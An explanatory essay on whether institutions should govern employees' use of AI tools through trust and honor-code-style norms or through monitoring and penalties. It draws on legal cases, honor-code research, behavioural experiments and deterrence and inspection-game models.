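# Trust or Checking: Norm-Based and Verification-Based Governance of AI Use Inside Institutions

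## Two ways to govern how staff use AI

Governing AI use inside a company, university or public agency means setting rules for how its members work with tools such as ChatGPT and getting them to follow those rules. An institution can rely on shared expectations, promises and people's willingness to admit breaking the rules. It can also monitor what people do and penalise breaches. Colleges have faced this choice over exams since the nineteenth century, and employers have faced it over AI since their staff began using chatbots in late 2022.

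An adviser at TMF Immigration Lawyers, a British firm, used ChatGPT for routine office work. He uploaded clients' decision letters from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for it to summarise, and pasted in his draft emails to clients to improve the wording. According to the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), this came to light incidentally, after the tribunal could not find a case he had cited in an appeal. The case did not exist, and its citation belonged to an equal pay dispute.

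The adviser first replied that "unequivocally" no language model had drafted the appeal, though the firm sometimes used AI to summarise decision letters. Before the hearing he conceded in a witness statement that AI was the only explanation left, and said the firm was now telling staff not to use AI for any work. At the hearing he guessed that he had clicked on the "AI Mode" of a Google search by accident. Under questioning he described the ChatGPT uploads, which he now recognised as a data breach. The judges agreed, and considered that the uploads had broken client confidentiality and waived legal privilege. They would have referred him to his regulators if he had not already reported himself over the false citation.

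If the firm had relied on norms from the start, it would have explained why a client's letter must not go to an outside company, asked staff to sign a promise, and perhaps pointed them to a safer tool (the judges suggested Microsoft Copilot for summaries). Only the adviser's own judgment could have stopped him from pasting in the letter. Afterwards, the firm would have depended on him, or on a colleague who had seen his screen, to report it. It would also have had a reason to be lenient, since staff who see a harsh response learn to keep quiet.

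A firm that relied on checks would have begun with a written rule and a notice that it keeps logs. Data loss prevention software, which inspects what leaves a company's computers, might have blocked the upload or warned him. Failing that, an auditor could have found the upload in the logs later, and the firm would have penalized him.

Neither approach would have done much about the invented case. Software that protects client data wouldn't normally flag a Google search, and a promise to disclose AI use helps little when users don't notice they are using AI. The problem was discovered only when someone tried to look up the citation.

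Norm-based governance relies on shared expectations, pledges, training and voluntary disclosure to secure compliance, with little or no checking. Verification-based governance relies on observation (supervision, logs, audits, detection tools) and on penalties for any breaches found. Workplace researchers have drawn similar distinctions. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, contrasted a "sanction-based command-and-control model" with approaches that draw on employees' own ethical judgments. In computer security, Washington State University's *Carrot or Stick?* describes a comparison between threat messages, which often accompany surveillance, and appeals to moral responsibility. These distinctions concern why people comply, while norm-based and verification-based governance differ in what the institution does. The two do not always correspond,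 since an employee whose laptop the company monitors may still follow the rules out of conscience.

### Three questions that debates run together

People who argue about AI at work often confuse what staff may do with AI, how the institution learns of a breach, and what happens to the person responsible. An institution can be strict about one of these without being strict about the others.

TMF ended up banning AI entirely. It promised to check citations, but the adviser described no way of finding out whether someone had used ChatGPT for an email, so the ban rested on trust. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had nearly the opposite arrangement for its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala. According to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*, he had an exception to use the chatbot while other employees did not, and his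 uploads of contracting documents marked "for official use only" set off automated warnings. The consequences are less clear. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed the matter internally, and Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala to ask what the exception had covered and what the review had found.

Detection can also carry almost no penalty. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a program that looks for AI software on company laptops. When it finds some, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge, without blocking the software.

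Norm-based and verification-based governance differ mainly in how breaches are discovered and, less sharply, in what happens afterward. They can share the same rule about what is allowed. A manager who asks for "more trust" may want looser permissions, less monitoring or milder punishment, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

### Shadow AI and concealed use

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work outside the employer's approved arrangements, whether or not anyone conceals it. The name comes from shadow IT, meaning software and hardware that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. The law firm Wilson Sonsini uses shadow AI in much this sense, for tools that employees take up without organizational approval or security review. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative industries, instead defines it as using AI tools at work without telling the employer.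 A survey using the first definition would count an employee who openly uses a private ChatGPT subscription for work, but a survey using the second would not.

It helps to keep three things apart, because each can occur without the others.

- Unapproved use: a copywriter at a company with no AI policy drafts slogans in a free chatbot and mentions it at the next team meeting. Nobody has approved this, but nobody has forbidden it either, and the copywriter hides nothing.
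- Prohibited use: in a New Zealand employment case that Prisk (2026), in *Employee Breaches Confidentiality by Using GenAI*, reported, an employee put confidential business information into an AI platform while preparing for a disciplinary investigation. This breached the confidentiality term in the employment agreement. An employer does not need an AI policy for some AI use to be against the rules.
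- Concealed use: an analyst's company pays for an AI assistant and encourages staff to use it. The analyst does so, and lets the manager believe that the report took two days of unaided writing.

Concealed use is AI use, permitted or not, that a person deliberately hides from their employer, colleagues or clients. It seems to be common. In a 2025 global study that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees avoided revealing when they had used AI, but this figure does not show how much of that use broke a rule.

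Staff can use an approved tool in a prohibited way. If the press reports are right and the exception did not cover those documents, CISA's acting director put the wrong data into a tool he was allowed to use. Staff can also use unapproved AI without meaning to. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), on critical infrastructure, lists AI features inside ordinary business software among the routes to unapproved use, along with consumer tools and personal accounts. If the British adviser's guess was right, his Google search was unintentional use of this kind.

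### What an employer wants to govern

Confidential data leaving the firm is the most obvious concern. CB Financial Services (2026) told the US securities regulator that its subsidiary Community Bank, in Pennsylvania, discovered on May 5, 2026 that someone had processed customer information, including names, social security numbers and dates of birth, with an unauthorized AI application. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers call it the first filing of its kind in which the cause was unauthorized AI use rather than an outside attack. The bank's systems kept running and the company expected no material financial damage, but it judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. The OECD's *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026) reports that an employee of the Japanese fitness company uploaded customers' names, health conditions and insurance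 numbers by mistake. Quick deletion limited the damage, but the upload was still a privacy breach. A check run the following week is too late to prevent this kind of harm.

Unreviewed AI output is a different problem, because an employer can inspect the work without knowing how anyone produced it. In the case that the Upper Tribunal considered alongside the adviser's, a judge could not trace four authorities as the lawyers had cited them. The tribunal has since changed its claim form. A legal representative must now confirm that each cited authority exists, that a reader can find it from the citation, and that it supports the point. Judges can check this pledge by looking up the cases, and anyone who signs and turns out to have cited false ones should expect a referral to the regulator. The tribunal also said that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more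 culpable than a lawyer who misses his own.

Employers also have to worry about insecure tools, especially agents with access to company systems. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly decides on actions and software tools carry them out. Canale and Soulis explain that an agent on an employee's laptop acts with that employee's privileges. It can install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services, and the scripts it leaves behind are software that nobody approved. They cite a vendor's figures from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to tools or data. Voluntary disclosure works less well here because the employee may not know everything the agent did.

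The last concern is honest attribution of work. Managers assess people on what they produce, and clients pay for that work on the understanding that a particular person exercised judgment. Usually the person who did the work knows how much of it came from AI and the employer does not, so disclosure helps more here than it does with agents.

### Traditional and modified honor codes

Much of the evidence on trust and checking comes from American colleges, whose honor codes go back to the College of William & Mary in 1779. Merhar, Fash and Kuncel (2024), in *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes*, say that an honor system differs from an ordinary academic integrity policy in that students establish, oversee and enforce the standards. A traditional honor code is a system of this kind, usually with a pledge, unsupervised exams, an expectation that students report peers, and a student tribunal.

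This model often, but not always, makes expulsion the only penalty. In Santa Clara University's *Do Honor Codes Work?* (2013), Gary Pavela, who helped to write a later kind of code, described automatic expulsion as the practice at the University of Virginia and the military service academies. But according to Merhar and colleagues, the Air Force Academy formally dropped it in 1960 and West Point in 1977.

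Pavela's own project was the University of Maryland's 1991 code, which he calls the first modified honor code. Modified codes, meant for larger campuses, keep the pledge and student involvement but allow supervised exams and seldom require peer reporting. Maryland gives students it finds responsible for cheating the grade XF, "failure due to academic dishonesty", and they can remove the X by taking a seminar on academic integrity. When a Harvard committee proposed a modified code in 2013, it kept staff in the exam room. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College proposes modified honor code* (2013), it did so partly because it expected peer reporting to work no better at Harvard than elsewhere.

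The boundary between the two types is loose. *Navigating the Toleration Clause* (Merhar, Fash and Kuncel, 2025) collects the wording of 25 colleges' reporting rules. Maryland's gives any member of the university who witnesses misconduct "the responsibility to promptly inform" the office in charge. In *Cheating and Honor*, McCabe (2024) counted a school as an honor code school if it had at least two of four features (a pledge, unsupervised exams, student-controlled hearings, some duty to report) and elements of a third. A campus with supervised exams can meet that definition, so a result about "honor codes" is not necessarily about leaving people unsupervised.

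A traditional honor code does not rely on trust alone either. Princeton's students have pledged their honor on exams since 1893, and until 2026 the faculty's rules forbade supervision. But the code also obliged students to report suspected violations. The deans Jarrett and Gordin (2026) explain in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* that the faculty regarded this duty as a substitute for supervision. If a student had to sit an exam away from classmates, the rules required a proctor, because the code's "twofold obligation" could not operate without peers in the room. Princeton has now decided to bring staff back into the exam room.

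Peer reporting is therefore a way for members to check on one another. Colleges vary widely in how much of it they require. William & Mary never required it, and its founders objected to "spies and informers". Hamilton College asks students who witness cheating to take appropriate action, which can be as little as tapping a pencil on the desk. At the Virginia Military Institute, failing to report a breach is itself a breach. Merhar and colleagues found honor codes at 40 of the top 100 American universities, only 13 of which had mandatory reporting. Codes without mandatory reporting are much closer to pure norm-based governance, and studies that group them with the others obscure the comparison that matters most to an employer.

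### From students to employees

Research on cheating is useful here because colleges have enforced much the same rule through trust on some campuses and supervision on others, and researchers have compared the results for six decades. William Bowers conducted the first large survey in 1964, covering almost 6,000 students on 99 campuses, and McCabe's later work covered nearly 200 campuses. Princeton offers a comparison within a single institution, since introducing proctors leaves the honor code itself unchanged, according to the deans' memo. People have used generative AI at work for only about four years, and there is no comparable body of research on it.

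The analogy has limits, because cheating on an exam defeats its purpose, while an employee who pastes a client's letter into a chatbot is usually trying to do the job better or faster. Gareth Fatchett makes this point about financial advisers in *ChatGPT does not know your client*, and Canale and Soulis describe shadow IT in general as mostly well-intentioned. An appeal to honesty is less effective when the act does not feel dishonest, but explaining the risk may work better with someone who means the firm no harm.

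Employers often want their staff to use AI, and they can remove much of the reason for using unapproved tools by providing an approved one. This may be the best remedy an employer has, but research on students doesn't show how well it works, because a college cannot offer its students an approved way to copy.

Many employers also own the laptops their staff use, so they can install software on them. Canale and Soulis's detector, for example, runs every hour on Windows machines that a company manages. Exam supervisors lack this access and have to spot a phone in someone's lap. Employers lose this advantage when staff use their own phones.

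Employers have legal duties that they cannot meet without knowing how staff use AI. Once CB Financial Services had judged its incident material, it had four business days to disclose it, and a company cannot disclose an upload that it never discovers. Students on honor code campuses, by contrast, typically help run the system, and Merhar and colleagues regard that ownership as the key to its success. Few employees write their company's AI policy or judge colleagues who break it, so an employer that copies only the pledge leaves out the part of the honor code that its defenders think matters most.

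## The case for relying on norms

Supporters of norm-based governance think that most members of an institution will follow a rule they regard as their own, and that monitoring them can weaken their motive to follow it. Donald McCabe, Linda Treviño and Gary Pavela reached this view by studying cheating at American colleges, and the psychologist Tom Tyler reached it by studying why people obey the law and, later, why employees obey their firms. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued that supervision can drive out goodwill. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, has since made a similar case about AI. In *Co-Intelligence* (2024), he advises employers to make it safe for staff to reveal how they use AI, to promise that no one will lose a job because of the time saved, and to reward people generously for sharing what works.

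### Why people keep rules that nobody enforces

A rule needs little enforcement once people hold it as a value of their own. McCabe, Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield looked for signs of this in a 1999 study of what students wrote about cheating in the comment space of a longer survey. The survey covered 31 American colleges and universities, about half of which had an honor code, and over 1,700 students left comments, more than 40% of those who responded. Students on honor code campuses wrote more about integrity and about belonging to a community that cared about it. They were also less inclined to make excuses for the cheating they admitted to. Yet students on both kinds of campus faced the same pressure over grades.

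The researchers attributed this more to the culture around the codes than to their text, meaning the discussions, the student involvement, and the repeated reminders that honesty mattered at the college. Their evidence has an obvious weakness, since students who care about honesty may choose honor code colleges, and those who write comments may care more than the rest. The finding is at most suggestive for employers, whose staff are seldom this involved in the rules.

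People also take their cue from what others do. In McCabe and Treviño's 1993 survey, students' beliefs about how much their peers cheated were more strongly linked to their own cheating than any other factor measured. Hall and colleagues, who interviewed students and staff at three state-assisted universities, concluded that students are more likely to cheat if the campus seems to tolerate it, but judged an honor code to be only a mild deterrent. *A Qualitative Analysis of College Students' Perceptions of Academic Integrity on Campus* found that students knew the rules well and blamed "a lack of enforcement" for the cheating around them. This weakens the case for relying on norms, because people soon stop seeing a rule as shared when others break it without consequence.

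This mechanism may even work against an employer. Employees can see or hear about colleagues who paste a client's letter into ChatGPT and finish early, but they cannot see a colleague decide against it.

Tyler argues that people judge an authority by whether it explains its decisions, listens to objections and applies its rules evenly. When they think it does, they come to see it as legitimate, meaning entitled to make the rules, and they feel obliged to follow them even when nobody would find out. Tyler and Steven Blader tested this in a 2005 article on two samples of employees, one of corporate bankers and a broader one drawn from many companies. They asked employees how likely their employer was to notice and punish rule-breaking, and whether they thought its rules were legitimate and in line with their own values. The answers about legitimacy and values predicted rule-following better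 than the answers about punishment.

These survey answers come from people at work, so they apply to AI policies more directly than the campus evidence does. They don't establish causation, because a conscientious person may both follow rules and think well of the people who make them. Still, Tyler's account points to some mistakes that employers can easily avoid, such as banning a tool without giving a reason, or letting the director use a chatbot that other staff can't, as CISA did.

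### What control does to willing people

If Tyler is right, many employees already have their own motive to comply. Frey worried that introducing control or penalties can weaken this motive, an effect called crowding out. People who behave well by choice can see themselves as trustworthy, and they reciprocate when their employer seems to trust them. Under supervision, they infer that the employer expects the worst, and they lose the credit for behaving well. Frey did not think this always happened. On this account, people react badly to interventions that feel controlling, but supportive ones can strengthen their motive.

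Money can have the same effect. When Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents near a proposed nuclear waste site in Switzerland, just over half were willing to accept it. Once the researchers added an offer of compensation, about a quarter were willing to.

The best-known experiment on control is a simple game that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran with students. One player, the agent, has 120 points and decides how many to give up. The other player, the principal, receives two points for each point given up. Before the agent chooses, the principal either leaves the choice free or sets a minimum. A purely selfish agent gives nothing unless forced, so a minimum would protect the principal against such an agent.

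In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006), principals usually received less when they required a minimum contribution than when they left agents free to choose. With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave 12.2 on average, compared with 25.1 when left free. With a minimum of 10 the averages were 17.5 and 23.0, and with a minimum of 20 they were 25.4 and 26.7. Most agents who reacted badly said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. The lowest minimum did the most harm, and the gap narrowed as the minimum rose because a higher minimum extracts more from selfish agents, which makes up for what willing agents withhold.

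Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the size of this effect. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the low and medium versions four times in 2012. Willing agents again gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to make control unprofitable. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as mixed, and Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the wider laboratory evidence in the same way. Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign of harm from control, although the workers did return favors. The evidence suggests that some people resent control, and that the cost to an employer depends on how many such people it has and how well control works on everyone else.

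Penalties can backfire too. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the child when parents arrived after closing time. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then began charging 10 shekels, under three dollars, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late, and dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. The other four centers changed nothing.

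Before the fine, the six centers averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The comparison centers' average gradually fell from 10 to about 8 over the same period.

To explain this, Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine than on the common reading that parents felt they had bought the right to be late. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were often late, so they had reason to be careful. The notice on the board gave them reason to believe that "a fine is the worst that can happen", and they tested this over the next few weeks. Ending the fine did not restore their uncertainty. Gneezy and Rustichini added that a very large fine would presumably have worked.

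The centers had always recorded who came late, and only the penalty changed, so the experiment is evidence about small penalties, not about surveillance. The closest workplace equivalent would be an AI policy that sets a trivial sanction, such as repeating the training module, for something staff had assumed was serious.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to isolate the mechanism. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money and left a partner with extra work. Adding a fine, payable to the partner, did not change average performance, because people whom the researchers had classed as caring about others performed less and self-interested people performed more. When the fine went to the experimenters instead, so that nobody could mistake it for compensation, the people who cared about others became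 more reliable than they were without a fine. This counts against any general claim that punishment drives out conscience, and suggests that people keep their sense of obligation when a penalty is clearly a penalty. Surveys of American adults, published in 2020, did not match the original finding. Respondents who imagined the day-care fine said it would make them more punctual, and their answers went back to the starting level once the fine was gone. But they were only imagining the fine, so the surveys can't settle what parents in Haifa did.

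### Checks that never come

The experiment most relevant to AI use tests rules that an institution announces but cannot enforce. In *Breaking bad*, Hakimov and Kajackaite (2022) had 756 members of the Spanish public play an online game of 20 rounds. In each round a player saw a number from 1 to 10 and reported it, and a higher report meant more euros if the computer picked that round for payment. The experimenters could tell who was lying. They asked one group for honesty and promised not to check. They told another group that each report had a 30% chance of being checked, and that a lie caught this way would earn nothing. They told a third group that it was equally likely to be under either arrangement. Some members of the third group were never checked, and after ten rounds they had good reason to be about 97% sure that they never would be.

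Simple algebra shows what the researchers expected. Let *y* be the number a player sees, *c* the discomfort of lying, measured in euros, and *k* the share of that discomfort that remains once checks are announced.

- Without checks, reporting a false 10 is worth 10 − *c*, so a player tells the truth when *y* is above that.
- With a 30% chance of a check, the false 10 is worth 7 − *kc* on average.
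- Checks therefore improve honesty only if *k* is greater than 1 − 3/*c*.

With no checks, a player for whom *c* is 6 lies after seeing a 1, 2 or 3. Checks stop this player from lying if they leave the discomfort intact, but if they halve it, the player lies as often as before. If the announcement halves the discomfort but the checks turn out not to exist, lying is worth 7, and the player lies after seeing anything up to 6.

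The results mostly fit. In the last ten rounds, players who had been told of checks that never happened were about 11 percentage points less truthful than players who had been promised none. When the researchers told another group that the chance of a check was 0.03%, its honesty did not differ significantly from that of the unchecked group, so the low chance of a check does not alone explain the lower honesty. Overall, working checks did no better than the promise not to check, under which 82% of reports were true. With working checks, more people lied at least once, but those who lied did so less often.

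This is useful evidence for defenders of norms. An employer that announces it monitors all AI use, but cannot see what staff do on their own phones, creates conditions close to those of the third group. Staff will gradually learn that the employer can't see everything it claims to monitor. But the same evidence suggests that an employer whose checks work loses nothing on average. The comparison is also imperfect, because the players knew they were lying, while staff who misuse a chatbot often see nothing dishonest in it.

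### Values-based and compliance-based ethics programs

Since the 1990s, large companies have tried versions of both approaches in their programs to prevent fraud, bribery and other misconduct. Compliance-based programs concentrate on rules, detection and discipline, while values-based programs try to get employees to share the company's ethical standards and act on them without prompting. Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies to find out which kind of program worked. They asked, among other things, how much misconduct employees saw, whether people would report a violation, and whether they felt able to bring bad news to their managers.

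The values-based approach did best. Good results were associated with leaders who took ethics seriously, fair treatment, rewards for ethical conduct, and policies that matched what the company did. The most damaging factor was employees' belief that the program existed to protect top management from blame, and a culture of unquestioning obedience was also harmful.

In *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), Weaver and Treviño report a similar pattern inside a single large financial services company. Employees who saw the company's ethics program as values-based did better on seven outcomes, and those who saw it as compliance-based did better on four, so rules and discipline were of some use. The same employee can also see both approaches in one program.

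Scott Killingsworth, a lawyer who advised companies on such programs, argued in *Modeling the Message* (2012) that what managers do sends "unmistakable messages which employees internalize and act upon", whatever the policy document contains. Killingsworth regards the effect on compliance and internal reporting as proven, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from surveys like these. A company with decent managers will tend to have both a program that employees respect and employees who behave well, so the program may have little to do with the good behavior. Still, the surveys studied employees under rules that their employers cared about, and they measured willingness to speak up, which the laboratory games did not.

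### The argument for AI at work

All of this supports an argument about AI that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers cannot see much of the AI use that matters to them.
2. They learn about unseen use only from people who feel safe telling them.
3. Surveillance and punishment make telling feel unsafe.
4. So an employer that relies on norms will find out more than one that relies on checks.

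The premise that much AI use is out of an employer's sight is strong for personal devices and for honest attribution of work, but fairly weak for confidential files leaving a managed laptop. On a company laptop, software can record which sites staff open and what they upload. An employer can also check the finished work, as the Upper Tribunal does with citations. However, staff also carry their own phones, and even a complete log leaves out much of what an employer wants to know. It can show that an analyst opened the approved assistant at ten o'clock, but not whether the analyst then exercised any judgment.

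The immigration adviser's case is an objection to the claim that employers learn about unseen use only from people who feel safe. He admitted his ChatGPT uploads under pressure, to judges who could damage his career. Defenders of norms can answer that the judges questioned him only because a false citation had already given him away, and that nobody had been looking for the uploads until then. Threats are good at extracting admissions when there is evidence to confront someone with, but they do little to uncover use that has left no trace.

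Safety may also not be enough. An analyst who gets credit for two days of unaided writing has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, even under a kind manager, so Mollick wants rewards as well as reassurance. The effect of rewards is uncertain. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, collected 1,568 estimates of how financial incentives affect performance and, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found zero or tiny effects in field experiments. A bonus might do more here, because admitting to a shortcut is easier than working harder for months. But it would have to outweigh what the analyst expects to lose, which may include a reputation for being quick and, if the manager doubles the workload, the time saved.

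The premise about surveillance and punishment is the most vulnerable of the three, because an employer can choose what to punish. It can discipline people for hiding AI use and protect those who admit to it, so that fear of discovery gives them a reason to come forward. The tribunal did something like this when it spared the adviser a referral because he had already reported himself. Falk and Kosfeld measured generosity, and Gneezy and Rustichini measured punctuality, so neither study tested whether control stops people from volunteering information. Hakimov and Kajackaite came closer with a game about truthful reporting, and found that working checks did not change overall honesty.

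Defenders of norms can answer that an amnesty helps only employees who believe in it. Logs that a company collects for security can turn up later in a dismissal hearing, and once this has happened to one person, the others have little reason to trust the promise. The six-company survey gives this argument some support, since employees responded worst to programs that they thought served their bosses. But it also limits the argument, because monitoring, unlike punishing people for what they volunteer, probably silences them only when they think it is meant to catch them out, and an employer has some influence over that.

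Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Monitoring can reduce voluntary disclosure and still reveal more breaches in total, because checks find some of them directly. Suppose that under norms staff disclose a share *n* of the breaches they know about. Under monitoring, checks find a share *s*, and staff disclose a smaller share *m* of the remainder. Norms reveal more only if *n* is greater than *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. If half of all breaches come to light under norms, and monitoring cuts disclosure to a fifth, then monitoring reveals less than norms when checks catch 30% of breaches (44% come to light) and more when they catch 40% (52%). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the case for norms is strongest where checks detect almost nothing and weakens as employers get better at detecting breaches.

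The count also depends on who comes forward. People who admit to a breach are likely to be the conscientious ones, and an employer that hears only from them may conclude that it has no serious problem. Self-reporting would be nearly useless against exam cheating, since the students a college most needs to find have the least reason to confess. The bias matters less at work, where most unapproved use comes from people trying to do their job. If a paralegal admits to using a free chatbot because the approved one cannot read scanned letters, the firm learns which tool to fix, and can then stop colleagues who said nothing from uploading letters to the free one.

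## The case for checking

Supporters of verification-based governance worry most about employees who never come forward and may go on uploading clients' letters to a free chatbot for years. They propose to deter these employees by making discovery likely enough, and unpleasant enough, that breaking the rule stops being worthwhile.

The modern theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. He thought offenders had much the same motives as everyone else but different things to gain and lose. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offenses as well as burglary, so applying it to office rules is a modest extension. In his model, the number of offenses depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment,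 and a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. Deterrence theory has therefore always allowed for the influence of norms, and Becker noted that education might make people more law-abiding and so reduce offenses without extra policing.

Becker's argument also has an awkward implication. If offenders respond only to the average punishment, meaning the chance of conviction times the penalty, an authority can halve the chance and double the penalty without weakening deterrence. The cheapest policy is then to convict very few offenders and punish them very harshly. Becker gave several reasons not to go that far. Offenders who like risk care more about the chance than the penalty, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme, and a society may dislike treating the few it catches so much worse than the rest. Employers face a simpler limit,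 since dismissal is usually the worst penalty they can impose.

Later research also favors raising the chance of discovery. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. When young people in Florida turn 18 and face the adult courts, for instance, their offending hardly changes. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. The law cut their arrests by about 20%, but probably cost far more than it saved. Yet in a randomized trial among people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay.

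Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory game in which some players could take from others. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. Contrary to Becker's worry about juries, heavier sanctions did not make the players who decided on punishment more reluctant to impose it, though the quality of the evidence did affect their decisions.

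Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught deters people because much of the penalty for an offense is informal. Once an arrest becomes known, friends and family disapprove and the offender loses social and economic standing, whatever the sentence. This probably applies even more strongly at work. An analyst who let a manager believe that a report took two days of unaided writing will be embarrassed as soon as the truth comes out. However, the embarrassment depends on colleagues thinking that the analyst did something wrong. In an office where everyone quietly uses the same free chatbot, the only penalty for being discovered is whatever the employer imposes.

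Most of this evidence comes from research on crime, and much of it concerns people with less to lose than a bank's staff. The sentencing studies also mostly compare long punishments with longer ones, so they don't show that a token penalty is enough. The small day-care fine in Haifa backfired even though detection was certain. Nagin says the consequences need not be draconian, but they do have to be unpleasant.

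### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how norms and checks fit together. A person breaks a rule when

*g* − *h* > *p* × *d* × *S*

- *g* is what the person gains by breaking the rule.
- *h* is the inner cost of breaking it, such as guilt or discomfort.
- *p* is the chance of a check.
- *d* is the chance that a check reveals the breach.
- *S* is the penalty, including any embarrassment.

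The detection probability is *p* × *d*. Suppose that pasting a client's file into an unapproved chatbot saves an employee work worth $100, and that the employee would see the penalty as a $2,000 loss. The table gives the share of cases the employer must check before breaking the rule is no longer worth it to the employee.

| Inner cost of breaking the rule | Every check reveals the breach (*d* = 1) | One check in four reveals it (*d* = 0.25) |
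|---|---|---|
| None (*h* = 0) | 5% | 20% |
| Strong (*h* = 60) | 2% | 8% |
| Mostly gone because of checking (*h* = 10) | 4.5% | 18% |

Norms and checks are substitutes here, so an employee who is strongly reluctant to break the rules needs less than half as much checking as one with no such reluctance. Employers gain most from strong norms when AI use is hard to detect, saving 12 checks in every 100 cases, compared with 3 when it is easy to detect.

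If checks reveal fewer than one breach in twenty, even checking every case won't deter an employee who feels no inner cost, because the average penalty is less than the $100 gain. An employee with an inner cost of $60 can still be deterred if checks reveal at least one breach in fifty. Below that rate, the employer has to raise the penalty, reduce the gain, or rely on people who would have complied anyway.

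The bottom row allows for crowding out. If checking cuts the inner cost from 60 to 10, the employer has to check more than twice as often as it would with the norm intact, but still slightly less often than if staff had never cared. Checking therefore remains useful despite crowding out on this scale.

### Fairness to people who comply

Without checks, following a rule puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose one analyst feels an inner cost of $120 from breaking the rule and a colleague feels none. The analyst does the work the slow way and gives up $100 worth of time on each file, which the colleague saves by breaking the rule. A manager who sees only the finished work may also think the colleague is better at the job. Over a year, the firm rewards the colleague for breaking its rule, and the analyst has good reason to feel cheated.

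Lax enforcement may eventually weaken the norm itself. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models a large population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. It assumes that people feel strong discomfort about breaking a rule when few others break it, and that this discomfort drops sharply once many do. In this model, an authority can lower its fines gradually with almost no effect until the fine passes a critical point and violations jump. Compliance then returns only if the fine rises well above its old level, because people no longer feel uncomfortable about breaking the rule.

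The jump depends on the shape they assumed for the discomfort, and they did not test it on data. But their model fits the complaints about lax enforcement that Hall and colleagues heard from students. It also gives employers a reason to start checking early, while people are still forming their habits with AI.

### When the employer cannot promise to check

The rate of checking is fixed in the model above. In practice, checks cost money, and an employer that keeps finding no violations will be tempted to stop. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications of this work to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

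In the basic game, an employee decides whether to break a rule and the employer decides whether to check, each without knowing the other's choice. If everyone complied, checking would waste money, so the employer would stop, and employees would then have no reason to comply. Once they broke the rule, checking would be worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, the employer sometimes checks and employees sometimes break the rule.

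To find the mixture, let *q* be the share of cases in which someone breaks the rule, *d* the chance that a check reveals a breach, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the loss that a successful check averts. A check gains the employer *q* × *d* × *L* − *c* on average, so the employer checks more when *q* is above *c* / (*d* × *L*) and less when it is below. Breaches therefore settle at that rate. If a check costs $20 and a successful one averts a $400 loss, the rate is 5% when checks reveal every breach and 20% when they reveal one in four.

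The penalty does not affect the breach rate in this result. Doubling it to $4,000 halves the rate of checking needed to make an employee indifferent between complying and breaching, from 5% to 2.5% in the simplest case. The employer cuts its checks to match, and breaches stay at 5%. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) call this the central paradox of the theory.

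The inner cost does not appear either, so slightly stronger norms also reduce checks but not breaches. Norms reduce breaches only if they deter enough employees that the share still willing to break the rule falls below *c* / (*d* × *L*). The employer then has no reason to check, and breaches equal that share.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that both sides can work all this out. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a test of the theory with 196 people in Leipzig. Over 30 rounds, some players could steal from one another and others could pay to inspect them. The theory predicted that a penalty of 25 points instead of 6 would leave theft at half of all cases but cut inspections from 83% to 20%. In fact, the heavier penalty reduced both, with a stronger effect on theft.

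In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, Rauhut (2015) raised the rewards for inspecting in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, which the theory does not predict. Heavier penalties may therefore be useful, and an employer has some reason to reward whoever does the checking.

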